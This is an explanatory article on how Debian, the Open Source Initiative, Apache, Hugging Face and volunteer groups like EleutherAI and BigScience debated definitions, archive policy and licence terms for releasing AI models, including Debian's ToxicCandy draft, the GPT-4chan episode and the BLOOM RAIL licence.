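# How volunteer open-source communities set norms for releasing powerful AI models

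## Open models and the bodies that make rules for them

Open-source software is software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on. Volunteers have written a great deal of it since the 1980s, and they built institutions to decide what counts as open source and what to distribute to users. Since 2018 those institutions have had to answer the same questions about artificial intelligence models, and the old rules fit models badly. Much of the argument has involved four organisations. Debian is a volunteer project that makes a free operating system. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a nonprofit that maintains the most widely used definition of open source. The Apache Software Foundation hosts several hundred software projects, and Hugging Face is a company that runs the main website for publishing and downloading models.

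People often confuse three questions about open models. The first is whether a model meets the definition of open. The second is whether a community will distribute it, which is a separate question because Debian, for example, also distributes software that it does not consider free. The third is whether volunteers may use AI tools to write their contributions. The same people argue about this on the same mailing lists, but it is unrelated to releasing models.

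### What a model consists of

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program, called inference code, that does arithmetic with them. The inference code loads the weights, turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 14 gigabytes, which is small enough to download at home.

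Developers produce a model's weights by training it. They collect data (text, images or other material) and write code that cleans it and splits it into fragments called tokens. They then write training code, which starts from random weights, compares the model's predictions with the real data, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this until the budget runs out. They usually also document the data, the method and the test results. They can publish any combination of the data, code, weights and documentation. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the data and training code are public.

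Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Anyone who has the source can change a line and recompile the program on a desktop computer. Someone who has only the binary can run the program but will struggle to change it, which is why every definition of free or open software requires source code.

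Model weights are much like a compiled binary, in that a machine produces them, people cannot read them, and the recipe for making them is separate. But rebuilding a large model from its recipe can take thousands of specialised processors running for weeks, which is more computing power than nearly any volunteer has. Weights are also much easier to alter than a binary. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, can change its behaviour considerably without the original training data, and for smaller models it needs only one graphics card.

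People disagree about how far the comparison with software holds. In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls it a misunderstanding to equate training data with source code. It gives the example of the Linux kernel, whose source code is written by people, can be read by others, and lets anyone reliably rebuild the binary. OSI argues that training a large language model is hard to replicate reliably, even for the people who did it the first time.

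The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) argument that training data are not source code because training is unpredictable seems weaker than it looks. Developers can remove some of the unpredictability by fixing the random starting values, the order of the data and the details of the arithmetic. This often reproduces the same weights, though training runs more slowly. Even if a model is hard to rebuild, its data could still be source, just as a program that took a month to compile would still have source code. OSI's legal argument is stronger. A hospital may have the right to train a model on patient records but not to publish them, so a rule requiring all the data would exclude such models. OSI adds that what people may reuse varies by country, as does the meaning of "public domain".

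The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which OSI published in October 2024, is based on OSI's list of what a developer needs to modify an AI system: the code that prepared the data, the code that trained the model, the weights, and whatever training data the maker can legally share. The list includes training code even though OSI has never required open-source programmers to use an open compiler. Compilers follow standards, so one can usually replace another. Training code has no such standard, and without it an outsider could not repeat or vary the training process.

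### Free software, open source and the ban on restricting use

The oldest rule these bodies inherited comes from the GNU Project, which the programmer Richard Stallman began in the 1980s to write a free operating system. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users have four freedoms, numbered 0 to 3: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute changed versions. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code.

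The GNU Project wrote its rules for free software with ordinary programs in mind, but some of them bear on powerful models. Developers may not impose their own purposes on users, and everyone must be allowed to use the software commercially. Software is not free if the developer can revoke the licence or later tighten its terms when the user has done nothing wrong. A developer who releases a model under a free licence and then discovers that it is dangerous therefore has no legal way to recall it.

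Debian wrote its own test, the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), in 1997. Bruce Perens drafted it, the other developers refined it in a month-long email discussion that June, and the project ratified it on 5 July. It forms part of the Social Contract, in which Debian (2022) promises its users that the system will remain entirely free. Most of its ten points are conditions on the licence, which must, for example, allow redistribution and modified versions and must not discriminate against persons or groups. Perens later removed the references to Debian, and the result became OSI's Open Source Definition. The two texts are still nearly the same, which is why an argument about a model in Debian easily turns into an argument with OSI.

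Point 6 is identical in both. A licence may not stop anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) explains that the main aim was commercial, since the drafters wanted businesses to join the community and feared "license traps" that would keep them out. The explanation doesn't mention dangerous uses, but the wording covers them too. A Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone use a model but forbids a list of harmful uses, therefore cannot meet either test, however sensible the list.

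OSI goes further on point 5, which covers persons and groups. A licence may warn users that export controls exist and remind them to obey the law, but it may not make compliance with those controls a condition of the licence. The GNU Project takes nearly the same position, arguing that a government's restrictions should not reach people outside its jurisdiction. Neither rule makes illegal conduct lawful, but both leave the enforcement of good behaviour to the state rather than to copyright licences.

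### The preferred form for modification

Point 2 of both the DFSG and OSI's Open Source Definition requires source code. The DFSG doesn't define the term, but the Open Source Definition adds that the source must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", and it rules out deliberately obscured code and the intermediate output of other tools. This is meant to stop publishers from releasing something that is technically source code but useless for editing.

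The phrase goes back to the GNU General Public License (GPL), as Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and former Debian leader, reminded a Debian mailing list in May 2025. In practice, he wrote, Debian already reads "source code" in the stronger sense. It requires JavaScript in the free part of its archive to come in the version that people edit, not just the compressed version that websites send to browsers. But models might be the first case where one artefact has several source codes, because some users prefer to retrain and others to fine-tune.

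The GNU Project similarly defines the source code of a developer's version as whatever form that developer changes in order to develop the program. The team that trained a model from scratch changed the data, the filters and the training code. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it changes the weights, and may never have seen the data. Both can honestly say that they work on the preferred form. The definition therefore allows two readings, which nobody had to choose between when source code meant text files. People who think source code should put outsiders on an equal footing with the original makers will want the data, while people who ask only what most people who adapt models actually edit will accept the weights.

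### Debian's archive

Debian sorts the software packages it distributes into areas and gives the rule for each area in its policy manual. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Area | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| main | Meets the DFSG, and needs nothing outside main to build or run | A small image classifier with free code, free tools and all its training data |
| contrib | Meets the DFSG itself, but depends on something outside main | A free transcription program that cannot work without non-free weights |
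| non-free | Fails the DFSG, or has patent or other legal problems | Weights whose licence forbids commercial use |
| non-free-firmware | Firmware that users' hardware needs; source code may be missing | The code that a wireless card loads when it starts |

Only the main area is part of the Debian distribution. Debian hosts the other areas and tracks their bugs as a service to users, but it doesn't host anything it has no permission to redistribute. Programs in main can't depend on anything outside it, so if Debian moves a set of weights out of main, every program in main that needs those weights must also move or be changed to work without them.

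The table leaves out the hard case, a model whose weights have a perfectly free licence but whose maker never published the training data. The licence passes every point, so the decision depends on whether the weights are source code. Firmware is a partial precedent, since Debian already ships firmware that has no available source and, since October 2022, may include it on its official installation media. But Debian's exception is based on need, because some computers cannot get online without the firmware, and few models are as necessary.

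Debian also reserves the right to keep files out of all its archives, whatever their licence, if their use or distribution would break a law or if there is "an ethical conflict in their distribution or use". Its ban on licences that restrict fields of use therefore does not oblige it to carry every file with an acceptable licence. On these grounds, a community could reject a model as too dangerous without changing its definition of freedom.

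### Who decides

In *How do open source projects make decisions* (2026), Courtney Robertson, a contributor to the web-publishing software WordPress, compares the rules that 16 projects and bodies use to settle disagreements. Some vote, some seek consensus, and others let one person, company or small group decide. Most combine two of these methods. The four organisations here also differ in how they settle disagreements.

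Under Debian's current constitution (Debian, 2022), its volunteer developers can settle almost anything by general resolution, a binding vote of all developers. Any developer may propose one, but K other developers must sponsor it, where K is the smaller of 5 and Q, and Q is half the square root of the number of developers. With 1,000 developers, Q is about 15.8, so a proposal needs five sponsors, and the quorum of 3Q is a little over 47. Voting normally lasts two weeks. Developers rank the options on the ballot, which always include "None of the above".

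Most resolutions need a simple majority, but replacing or amending the DFSG takes three votes in favour for every one against. The majority required for a resolution about AI models therefore depends on whether it changes the guidelines or only interprets them. If developers disagree about what the constitution requires, the Project Secretary decides.

Few questions reach a ballot. An elected Project Leader appoints delegates, including the FTP Masters, who run the archive, review new packages and publish the project's working interpretation of the DFSG. The Leader can replace delegates but cannot reverse their decisions. The developers can reverse them by resolution, and a proposal with 2K sponsors (ten, on the figures above) can put a decision on hold immediately, until a quick vote on whether the hold should last. The constitution doesn't oblige anyone to do any work, so even if a majority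 votes to permit a model in main, nobody has to package it.

At Apache, each project governs itself through a project management committee, whose members cast the binding votes. Many decisions are made without a vote. A contributor announces a plan and goes ahead if nobody objects within a period such as three days, a practice that the Apache Software Foundation calls lazy consensus and sums up as "silence gives assent". When people do vote on a change to the code, it needs three votes in favour, and a single vote against blocks it if the objector gives a technical reason. A release needs approval from three committee members and more approvals than objections, but nobody can veto it. New projects first spend time in an incubator, where a second committee must also approve each release.

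Apache projects govern themselves except on legal matters. The Apache Software Foundation takes legal responsibility for every release, which protects the volunteers who made it, and in return it sets the legal terms. Its Legal Affairs Committee decides which outside licences projects may accept. In its guidance, the foundation tells projects that datasets and models need clear licensing and provenance before they enter a repository, and that they should ask the legal mailing list when in doubt. Apache and Debian both treat contributors as volunteers, although many have employers who pay for their time. The Apache foundation pays some people to run its servers and administration, but not to write its projects' code.

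The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a volunteer board with final authority, and a paid executive director and staff do the daily work. Its *board of directors* page describes twelve seats. Individual members vote on four, affiliated organisations vote on another four, and the board fills the rest. The votes are advisory and the board makes every appointment, though OSI says that the board has generally followed the voters. Robertson reports a similar pattern for the programming language Python, whose founder or a delegate sided with the community in 99 per cent of the proposals where the community had a view. The power to overrule voters or a community can therefore go unused for years, but it matters in the few cases where the two sides disagree.

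The Open Source Initiative (OSI) did not hold its 2026 election. In *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), it explained that many people had reasonably expected its elections to work as elections normally do, and that the confusion had cost it trust. The board set up a working group to recommend a better method by September, and the group was still posting updates on 2 December.

OSI has less control than its reputation suggests. It approves licences and other legal terms, but it has said it will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. It also distributes no models. If a company calls a model open source when it doesn't meet OSI's definition, OSI can object publicly and hope that journalists, customers and lawmakers take its side.

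Hugging Face is a business, and its paid staff decide what the site will host and on what conditions, without a user vote. It is included here because it has also convened large volunteer projects. BigScience brought together more than a thousand researchers to train a language model, and BigCode, run jointly with the software company ServiceNow, built models that write code. Most participants worked for other institutions and joined in their own time or their employer's. They had no existing guidelines to interpret, so they wrote their own release terms.

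## Debian's first attempt to classify trained models, from 2018

Debian's volunteers were arguing about trained models well before anyone was releasing powerful ones. In *legal questions regarding machine learning models*, Mathieu Blondel (2009) asked Debian's legal mailing list whether a developer could release a model under a free licence without its training data, and whether Debian could package that model. Blondel had in mind applications like speech recognition, where a model might take up a few megabytes and its data a few gigabytes, and training might take days. It seemed impractical to expect Debian's developers to rebuild such a model, so Blondel suggested shipping it with a note on where to download the data.

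Josselin Mouette replied by comparing a model to a flat picture rendered from a three-dimensional scene. Debian already accepted such pictures without the scene, because people can edit the picture itself. Mouette thought a model could also be its own source, as long as people found it useful to adjust the parameters by hand, but left the decision to the FTP Masters. Another participant objected that the recipients of a free work need its source form, whatever that turns out to be for a model. Neural networks don't easily meet Mouette's condition, because nobody can usefully edit millions of weights by hand, though they come closer to meeting it if fine-tuning counts as adjustment.

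### Leela Zero and the 2018 discussion

In July 2018, a Debian volunteer was packaging Leela Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and is modeled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. This prompted Mo Zhou (2018) to post *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications* to Debian's main development list under the name "Lumin". He asked whether a trained network released under the GPL, a free software license, is really free, and whether such networks belong in contrib, Debian's section for free software that depends on non-free software.

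At this point Zhou was more worried about hardware than data. Nearly everyone trained networks with cuDNN, a proprietary library for Nvidia's graphics processors that could make training more than 100 times faster. A network that took a day to train with cuDNN would take months on an ordinary processor. So people who used only free software could not in practice modify or rebuild the network, even though its licence let them. Jonas Smedegaard was not convinced, arguing that a job that takes 100 times longer is still possible.

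When Zhou asked whether such a network was free, Ian Jackson answered "No. No." Jackson argued that anything in main should be buildable from source using only what is in main, and that the source of a trained network is its training data. Jackson also thought that a GPL-licensed network without its data was probably illegal to redistribute, because it would lack the preferred form for modification that the GPL requires.

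Russ Allbery, who maintained Debian's package of the backgammon program gnubg, tested this with an analogy. He asked whether Debian could package a free table of astronomical measurements if NASA published it without the code and exact observations that produced it. Jackson said yes, because a user who thinks one star's brightness is wrong can type in a better figure. A user who dislikes a network's answers can't correct them this way, because the fault is spread across the weights. Without the data and the training software, the user can't retrain the network either, even with rented hardware. Jackson described such users as "subordinated" to the people who chose the data. He added that networks have terrible problems with bias, while nobody had reported racial bias in an asteroid catalogue.

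Russell Stuart reached the opposite conclusion, in a message that Zhou quoted at length. A system like AlphaGo Zero generates its own games, so its developers have no collected data to hide. Stuart regarded the weights as the source, because a similar AI could use them to change the program, even if people could not. Stuart guessed that retraining might cost about $1 million, but thought this differed from the cost of other development only by "a few added noughts". Stuart thought that if DeepMind released its code under a suitable licence, along with some trained networks, Debian would be wrong to refuse the networks.

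The complaint did not fit Leela Zero well. Debian's package contained no weights, and the Leela Zero project had published its training code and put more than a terabyte of volunteers' games in the public domain, so the obstacle to rebuilding the network was computing power. When the Linux news site LWN covered the debate, its readers disagreed about how serious that obstacle was. In LWN's *Comments on "Deep learning and free software"* (2018), one reader estimated that 20 computers costing about $100,000 could do this kind of training in a day or so, and another replied that for many networks the figure was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

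Zhou's closing summary was gloomy. He saw two main problems: the licences on large datasets and the difficulty of modifying or reproducing a network with free software alone. Developers had raised nearly the same points at Debian's 2012 conference, and he saw no progress since then.

### The ToxicCandy category

In May 2019 Zhou wanted to package a collection of data and models for NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, and decided that Debian needed a written rule. In *A humble draft policy on "deep learning v.s. freedom"*, Zhou (2019) proposed three categories of trained model and called the draft conservative and "overkilling". The table gives the conditions for each category after an early correction.

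| Category | Licence on the model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Free Model | Free | Explicitly under a free licence; the model should be reproducible with a fixed random seed |
| ToxicCandy Model | Explicitly free | Unknown or non-free |
| Non-free Model | No explicit free licence | Unknown or non-free (one of several conditions, any of which is enough) |

Zhou's first definition of a non-free model covered any model trained from unknown or non-free data. Ben Hutchings noticed that this included every ToxicCandy model, so Zhou changed the definition to separate the two categories by licence. A maker who keeps the data secret can therefore move a model out of the non-free category just by attaching a free licence to the weights, without revealing anything more about how it was made. Zhou chose the name ToxicCandy to warn developers about such releases, which he regarded as common and often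 the work of "warm hearted" people who wanted to share their results.

Zhou explained his reasons more fully on a personal page, *Deep Learning & Debian Development* (2019). He argued that training code and data together produce a network. Without the code, nobody can fully understand how the developers obtained the weights, and without the data, nobody can even try to reproduce them, let alone modify them. Withholding either one violates the freedom to study and change a program. Zhou suspected that the GPL's vague notion of source was pushing developers towards permissive licences such as MIT, which don't require source. These licences avoid the legal difficulty but leave users no better able to study or change the network.

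The claim about modification goes too far. Zhou himself had written in 2018 that meaningfully modifying a network usually means fine-tuning it, which does not need the original data. The argument is stronger for someone who wants to find out why a model is biased, remove a set of documents from its training, or check whether its maker planted something in it. Those tasks need the data, or at least much of it.

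Andy Simpkins wanted to make the Free category stricter. Simpkins argued that unless Debian could reproduce the same result from the same data, it could not verify that the maker had trained on that data, and should treat the model as ToxicCandy until it could. Sam Hartman disagreed, arguing that Debian could be confident a model was free if it had done the training itself, and that reproducibility was no more of a problem for models than for other software. Hartman said Debian should not "penalize people for being new and innovative".

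The most substantial objection came from Osamu Aoki (2019), in *Concern for: A humble draft policy on "deep learning v.s. freedom"*. Aoki noted that Debian already had trained data in main, and that enforcing the draft would remove mozc, one of the most popular programs for typing Japanese. Google had trained mozc's language data on material it never published. Aoki's other example was a Japanese dictionary, 800 megabytes compressed, that included parameters trained on a government-funded text collection. That collection was sold on DVDs at a high price, with limits on use and redistribution. Anyone could retrain the dictionary on additional text with the free tool mecab, and to Aoki that was enough, because Debian had never asked how such data were made, just as it didn't ask which camera took a wallpaper photograph. Requiring the original data could also oblige Debian to distribute tens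 of gigabytes for a single package.

Aoki also thought the name "ToxicCandy" would stop people from judging the matter rationally. Zhou offered "SemiFree" instead, but the original name remained in use. Hartman liked it because it conveyed in two words that such a model is both appealing and a problem.

The draft also had a provision about danger, unrelated to licences. Carefully designed changes to a network's input can disrupt or even control its response, so Zhou wanted developers to discuss on the main mailing list any package that used a network for a critical task. His examples were face-recognition logins, voice assistants that run commands, and machines such as cars and robot arms. This was the only part of the draft that resembled a safety review, and it applied to what a program did rather than how open its model was.

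In July 2019 Zhou renamed the document ML-Policy and announced in *Preparing: ML-Policy* (2019) that he hoped to merge it into Debian's official policy manual. He also split off a "Sourceless" category for models that would cause no serious problem if they misbehaved. By version 0.2, which he described in *Quick Bits* (2020), he had removed that category and the definition of critical tasks because they complicated matters. As a concession to Aoki's point, he added a whitelist of acceptable ToxicCandy models so that the policy "won't kill things like the input methods". He also added rules for programs that combine several models or mix free and non-free material.

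### The backgammon program

The best-known case of the older practice is gnubg, a backgammon program that includes the weights of a neural network. In a talk, *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)*, the Debian developer Andrea Pappacoda (2025) noted that Debian has distributed gnubg since 2001 and that "nobody cared" about the weights for more than 20 years. The weights are in main, where Debian also keeps trained networks for speech, image recognition and reading scanned text without their data or training programs.

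During the 2018 discussion, Allbery argued that gnubg's weights were the preferred form for modification. The network had learned largely by playing against itself, and as far as he knew, its developers held no special data that users lacked. To improve it, they would train the existing network further or start again, as any user would.

By April 2025, when Debian's developers were considering a resolution on models without training data, Allbery was less sure. He acknowledged that gnubg's weights had no source under the proposed definition, and said that as maintainer he hadn't thought much about the question because the package predated "the whole LLM craze". He suspected that no source existed anywhere, since the authors had done much of the training by hand. In another message, Allbery (2025) wrote that Debian had historically not applied its source requirement to models' training data,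 and that it was not obvious to him from the guidelines' wording that this was correct.

Stefano Zacchiroli, the former Debian leader, had already found a training program under the GPL and a set of training data with no declared licence, partly through links that people on gnubg's mailing list had sent him privately. He couldn't run any of it. The first obstacle was that the code was written in Python 2, an obsolete version of the language.

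His findings undercut the 2018 defence of gnubg, which depended on the authors having nothing that users lacked. They also make the program a ToxicCandy model by Zhou's 2019 wording, because its licence is free and the status of its data is unknown. Allbery and Zacchiroli doubted that anyone could hold copyright in records of backgammon games, but Zacchiroli did not see how Debian could accept unlicensed data here and refuse it elsewhere. He thought gnubg could probably stay in main under a stricter rule if somebody did the significant work needed to rerun the training at least once.

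The training material had become unavailable over time, as old files do, and nobody had hidden it to gain an advantage. A test based on access to data treats this kind of loss the same way as a company's deliberate secrecy.

### An unofficial policy and the question of who decides

ML-Policy began as Zhou's own project and moved to the Debian Deep Learning Team, which packages machine-learning software. The draft was not binding. The LWN reader danpb (2024), in a comment on *Debian policy*, quoted a disclaimer at the top that described it as unofficial and not the view of the Debian Project.

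Package maintainers consulted the draft even though it was not official policy. In *RNNoise's model and DFSG* (2021), someone who had been reading it asked whether Debian's main archive could include the model from RNNoise, a noise-removal library, and pointed out that some packages already contained it. In January 2025, Zacchiroli complained that many people, possibly including some Debian members, wrongly assumed the draft was the project's official position. The Open Source Initiative probably added to the confusion by titling a podcast interview with Zhou *Why Debian won't distribute AI models any time soon*, when Debian had made no such decision.

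Zhou tried to change this in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative was about to publish OSAID, which does not require makers to release all their training data. He told other developers that he would draft a general resolution to state Debian's disagreement. A few days later, on 26 October, he wrote to the debian-project list, "No data, no trust. No data, no security. No data, no freedom." He proposed that Debian agree on how to judge models instead of waiting for the FTP Masters to interpret "binary blobs case-by-case", and asked whether that would require a vote. His opinion had hardly changed in six years, and he still considered ToxicCandy the most important concept in the policy.

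Zacchiroli answered that a vote can be an effective way to decide but is a poor way to build consensus. He wanted to hear from the FTP Masters first, because a resolution might otherwise interfere with their delegated work. If they agreed with ML-Policy, they could make it official themselves without a vote. Gunnar Wolf agreed about consensus but favoured a vote, because only a vote could establish the opinion of the whole project. He wanted the FTP Masters to help with the wording, and hoped that a clear result would influence people outside Debian, who might license their datasets more freely if they knew what Debian would accept. Another participant, who was not involved in Debian's machine-learning work, doubted that the FTP Masters' delegation was meant to cover such a decision.

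Zhou did not need the FTP Masters' permission, because a resolution can overrule delegates. Zacchiroli's route would have been quicker, but it would have carried less weight with the Open Source Initiative, and a small team can later revise its own interpretation. Wolf's route would have settled the matter more firmly, but it risked committing the project to a rule that the people who run the archive found unworkable.

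Developers in the thread also mixed up objections to secret data with objections to restrictive licences. Carter attacked OSAID by citing Llama 3, a Meta model whose licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission and whose terms forbid uses such as operating heavy machinery. Zacchiroli agreed that the terms were "horrific" but pointed out that Meta would have to drop them to comply with OSAID. While the Open Source Initiative was drafting OSAID, he had tried and failed to make access to training data compulsory, and he wanted Debian to criticise the definition "for the right reasons".

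Zacchiroli repeated his question about the FTP Masters in January 2025, this time copying them in. Zhou circulated a draft resolution the next month and noted that he had not yet asked the FTP Masters for their opinion. He formally proposed the resolution in April and later withdrew it.

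## Volunteer model builders write release terms, 2020 to 2023

While Debian's volunteers were working out how to classify other people's models, other volunteers had begun training their own. These model builders had to decide whether to release their models and, if so, on what terms.

### EleutherAI's case for release

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and offered it only as an online service. That July Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group became EleutherAI. It published a large text collection called the Pile at the end of 2020, the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, in early 2022. Stella Biderman, who later led the group, told the US Senate that the founders thought withholding GPT-3 stifled research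 on what such models can do, where they fail and how they are biased.

Leahy had faced the same decision alone in 2019, after building a copy of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. People who worked on AI risk persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent, and he held it back. EleutherAI reached the opposite conclusion about much larger models and gave its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

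Much of EleutherAI's case for releasing large models concerned safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to understand its internals, and studying small models is no substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, which EleutherAI took as good evidence that models of that size were "not world-endingly dangerous". Researchers therefore had a chance to do this work before dangerous models arrived. But EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

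EleutherAI also argued that withholding models would achieve little. It attributed more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 to the paper that announced it, because the paper showed that making a known design bigger would work. Well-funded groups could then copy it, and several companies and institutes already had. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors would do more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that nobody could stop them from getting the technology. On disinformation, it compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with doctored pictures without banning the software. It suspected that companies restricted access partly because doing so required little sacrifice and made them look responsible.

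The argument depends heavily on these percentages, which are guesses. A free download matters most to people who could never train a model themselves, such as spammers and people running harassment campaigns. If they cause a large share of the harm, it is irrelevant that governments and big companies can build their own models. EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could. But its largest release by early 2022 was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

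The safety argument is better, but it only works for a group behind the frontier. EleutherAI could cite GPT-3 as proof that a model of that size was safe enough to release because OpenAI had already deployed it, but a frontier developer has no such evidence. EleutherAI also didn't propose a way to choose a stopping point between GPT-3's size and a quadrillion weights. Leahy told VentureBeat that bias problems would naturally follow if people put such models into products as they were, without wider investigation, and he hoped academics would use the released models to investigate.

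EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Its own releases matter less now because large open-weight models are easy to find. Since becoming a nonprofit, it has compiled the Common Pile, a training collection of only openly licensed text. Its early models lacked safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and it now works on such safeguards for open-weight models.

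### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about his model GPT-4chan (The Gradient, 2022). He had fine-tuned GPT-J, one of those early models, on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse, and then let bots running the model post there. By his account, they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them.

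Hugging Face first decided to keep the model online. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the documentation and Kilcher's video both warned clearly about the model's problems, and that the company had switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. He also thought it useful for researchers to see what a model trained on such material would do. The model had done slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

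Critics argued with Kilcher on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. One proposed copying the rules for sensitive medical datasets, where researchers must apply for access and sometimes pass an ethics course. Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that was possible only with his model and not with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quoted João Gui of the AI company Cohere, who thought it better to remove the weights completely.

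On 7 June, after more than 1,000 downloads, Delangue announced that his team had rushed out a first version of access controls. Fortune (2022) reported that he also called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". He wrote that Hugging Face would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. The company then blocked downloads indefinitely while it considered how to give access only to researchers. A forum post, *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan*, quotes the notice that replaced the files, which cited the model's "research scope" and the risk that people would intentionally use it to generate harmful content such as hate speech.

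Within days, Hugging Face went from hosting the model with warnings to blocking it entirely, and it described the case as unprecedented. Its staff made the decision without a vote or a written rule to settle the matter, though public complaints from users influenced them. By the time of the block, people had already copied the model elsewhere.

Kilcher had a point about the weights, since GPT-J could already produce abuse and other people could have repeated the fine-tuning. But his question did not cover the bots, which had posted among people who had not agreed to take part. On 21 June, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement, organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University, whose title condemned the "deployment" of GPT-4chan. Hugging Face could control only the download. EleutherAI had no legal grounds to object to the download or the bots, because it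 had released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use a model for any purpose.

### BigScience organises a release

BigScience was finishing its own model that same month, and its members had been discussing misuse for more than a year. The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French public bodies that provide and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) in *BigScience*, the founders wanted to avoid a "train first, ask questions later" approach. They listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values in their application for computing time. They planned from the start to release the model publicly, but still had to decide which terms to attach.

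More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and the organisers could trace direct contributions from 365 of them. They came from 38 countries. Only 24 people answered a closing survey, and most of them were not paid specifically for the work. The project began with ten working groups and ended with about 30, covering subjects from engineering to law, and people could start new groups as they saw a need. Groups were supposed to address the concerns of everyone affected or with relevant expertise before making decisions. Members discussed the project's ethical charter in live meetings and written comments, but few took part until a first draft existed. The organisers then had members adopt the final version through a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for the debate.

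BigScience found it hard to decide by consensus while working to a fixed slot on a supercomputer. When decisions stalled near a deadline, Hugging Face often contributed its own staff and money. Two of its employees also managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without that help. BigScience is therefore good evidence that volunteers can write norms together, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a company's support.

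The data governance group wanted the people who own or appear in a text to have some say over its use. It designed an international organisation in which data owners and hosts would sign agreements about what the data could be used for, but had no time to set it up before training. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) lists the steps the team took instead. The team asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept each source separate until late in the process so that it could treat them differently. It added a language if at least three fluent speakers committed to choosing the sources and guiding the processing. But 38 per cent of the training text came from OSCAR, a collection scraped from the web, for which getting individual permission was impossible. The team used software to remove personal details such as social security numbers from that part.

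The finished collection had 498 datasets, and BigScience published 223 of them. Licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original owners kept it from sharing the others, though researchers could apply to join projects that studied the whole collection. A rule that an open model must come with all its data would have excluded BLOOM, although its makers documented their data far more fully than most developers did.

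BigScience first considered a licence that banned commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that members found "commercial" hard to define and often a poor guide to harm, since a company might use the model harmlessly and an unpaid hobbyist might use it to harass people. Members decided to restrict particular uses instead, and drew up the list from the model's documentation, their own opinions, scientific evidence and the draft of the EU's AI Act. The people who developed the licence describe conversations and working groups, and none mentions a vote on it.

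### What the BLOOM licence allows and forbids

The BigScience (2022) licence is dated 19 May, and the group released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in early July. The licence lets anyone copy, modify, host and redistribute the model free of charge, including for commercial purposes, and the copyright grant is irrevocable. BigScience claims no rights in the text that users generate. The accompanying code had its own open-source licence, Apache 2.0, so the BLOOM licence's restrictions cover only the model and anything derived from it.

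"Derived" is a broad term here. It includes fine-tuned versions, but also new models that someone trains on BLOOM's output to make them behave like BLOOM. Offering the model as an online service counts as distributing it. Attachment A, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) reproduces in full, lists 13 forbidden uses:

| Clause | Forbidden use |
|---|---|
| a | Breaking any applicable law |
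| b | Exploiting or harming minors |
| c | Producing or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others |
| d | Producing or spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone |
| e | Producing or spreading text without clearly stating that a machine wrote it |
| f | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others |
| g | Impersonating others |
| h | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations |
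| i | Discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality |
| j | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age, to distort behaviour in a harmful way |
| k | Discriminating on legally protected characteristics |
| l | Giving medical advice or interpreting medical results |
| m | Use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum, such as predicting who will commit a crime |

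Some of these clauses prohibit malicious uses, while others prohibit uses for which the model isn't reliable enough. A doctor who uses BLOOM to explain a test result breaks clause l, even though they mean no harm. Clause a makes obeying the law a condition of the licence, and OSI does not allow open-source licences to do this with export controls.

The use restrictions are meant to stay with the model when it is shared or modified. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative may choose their own licence for it, but must include the restrictions as an enforceable term, tell recipients about them and require their own users to comply. The *FAQ* of the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, compares this to copyleft, the rule in licences like the GPL that modified versions must carry the same freedoms. BigScience used a similar mechanism to pass on restrictions rather than freedoms.

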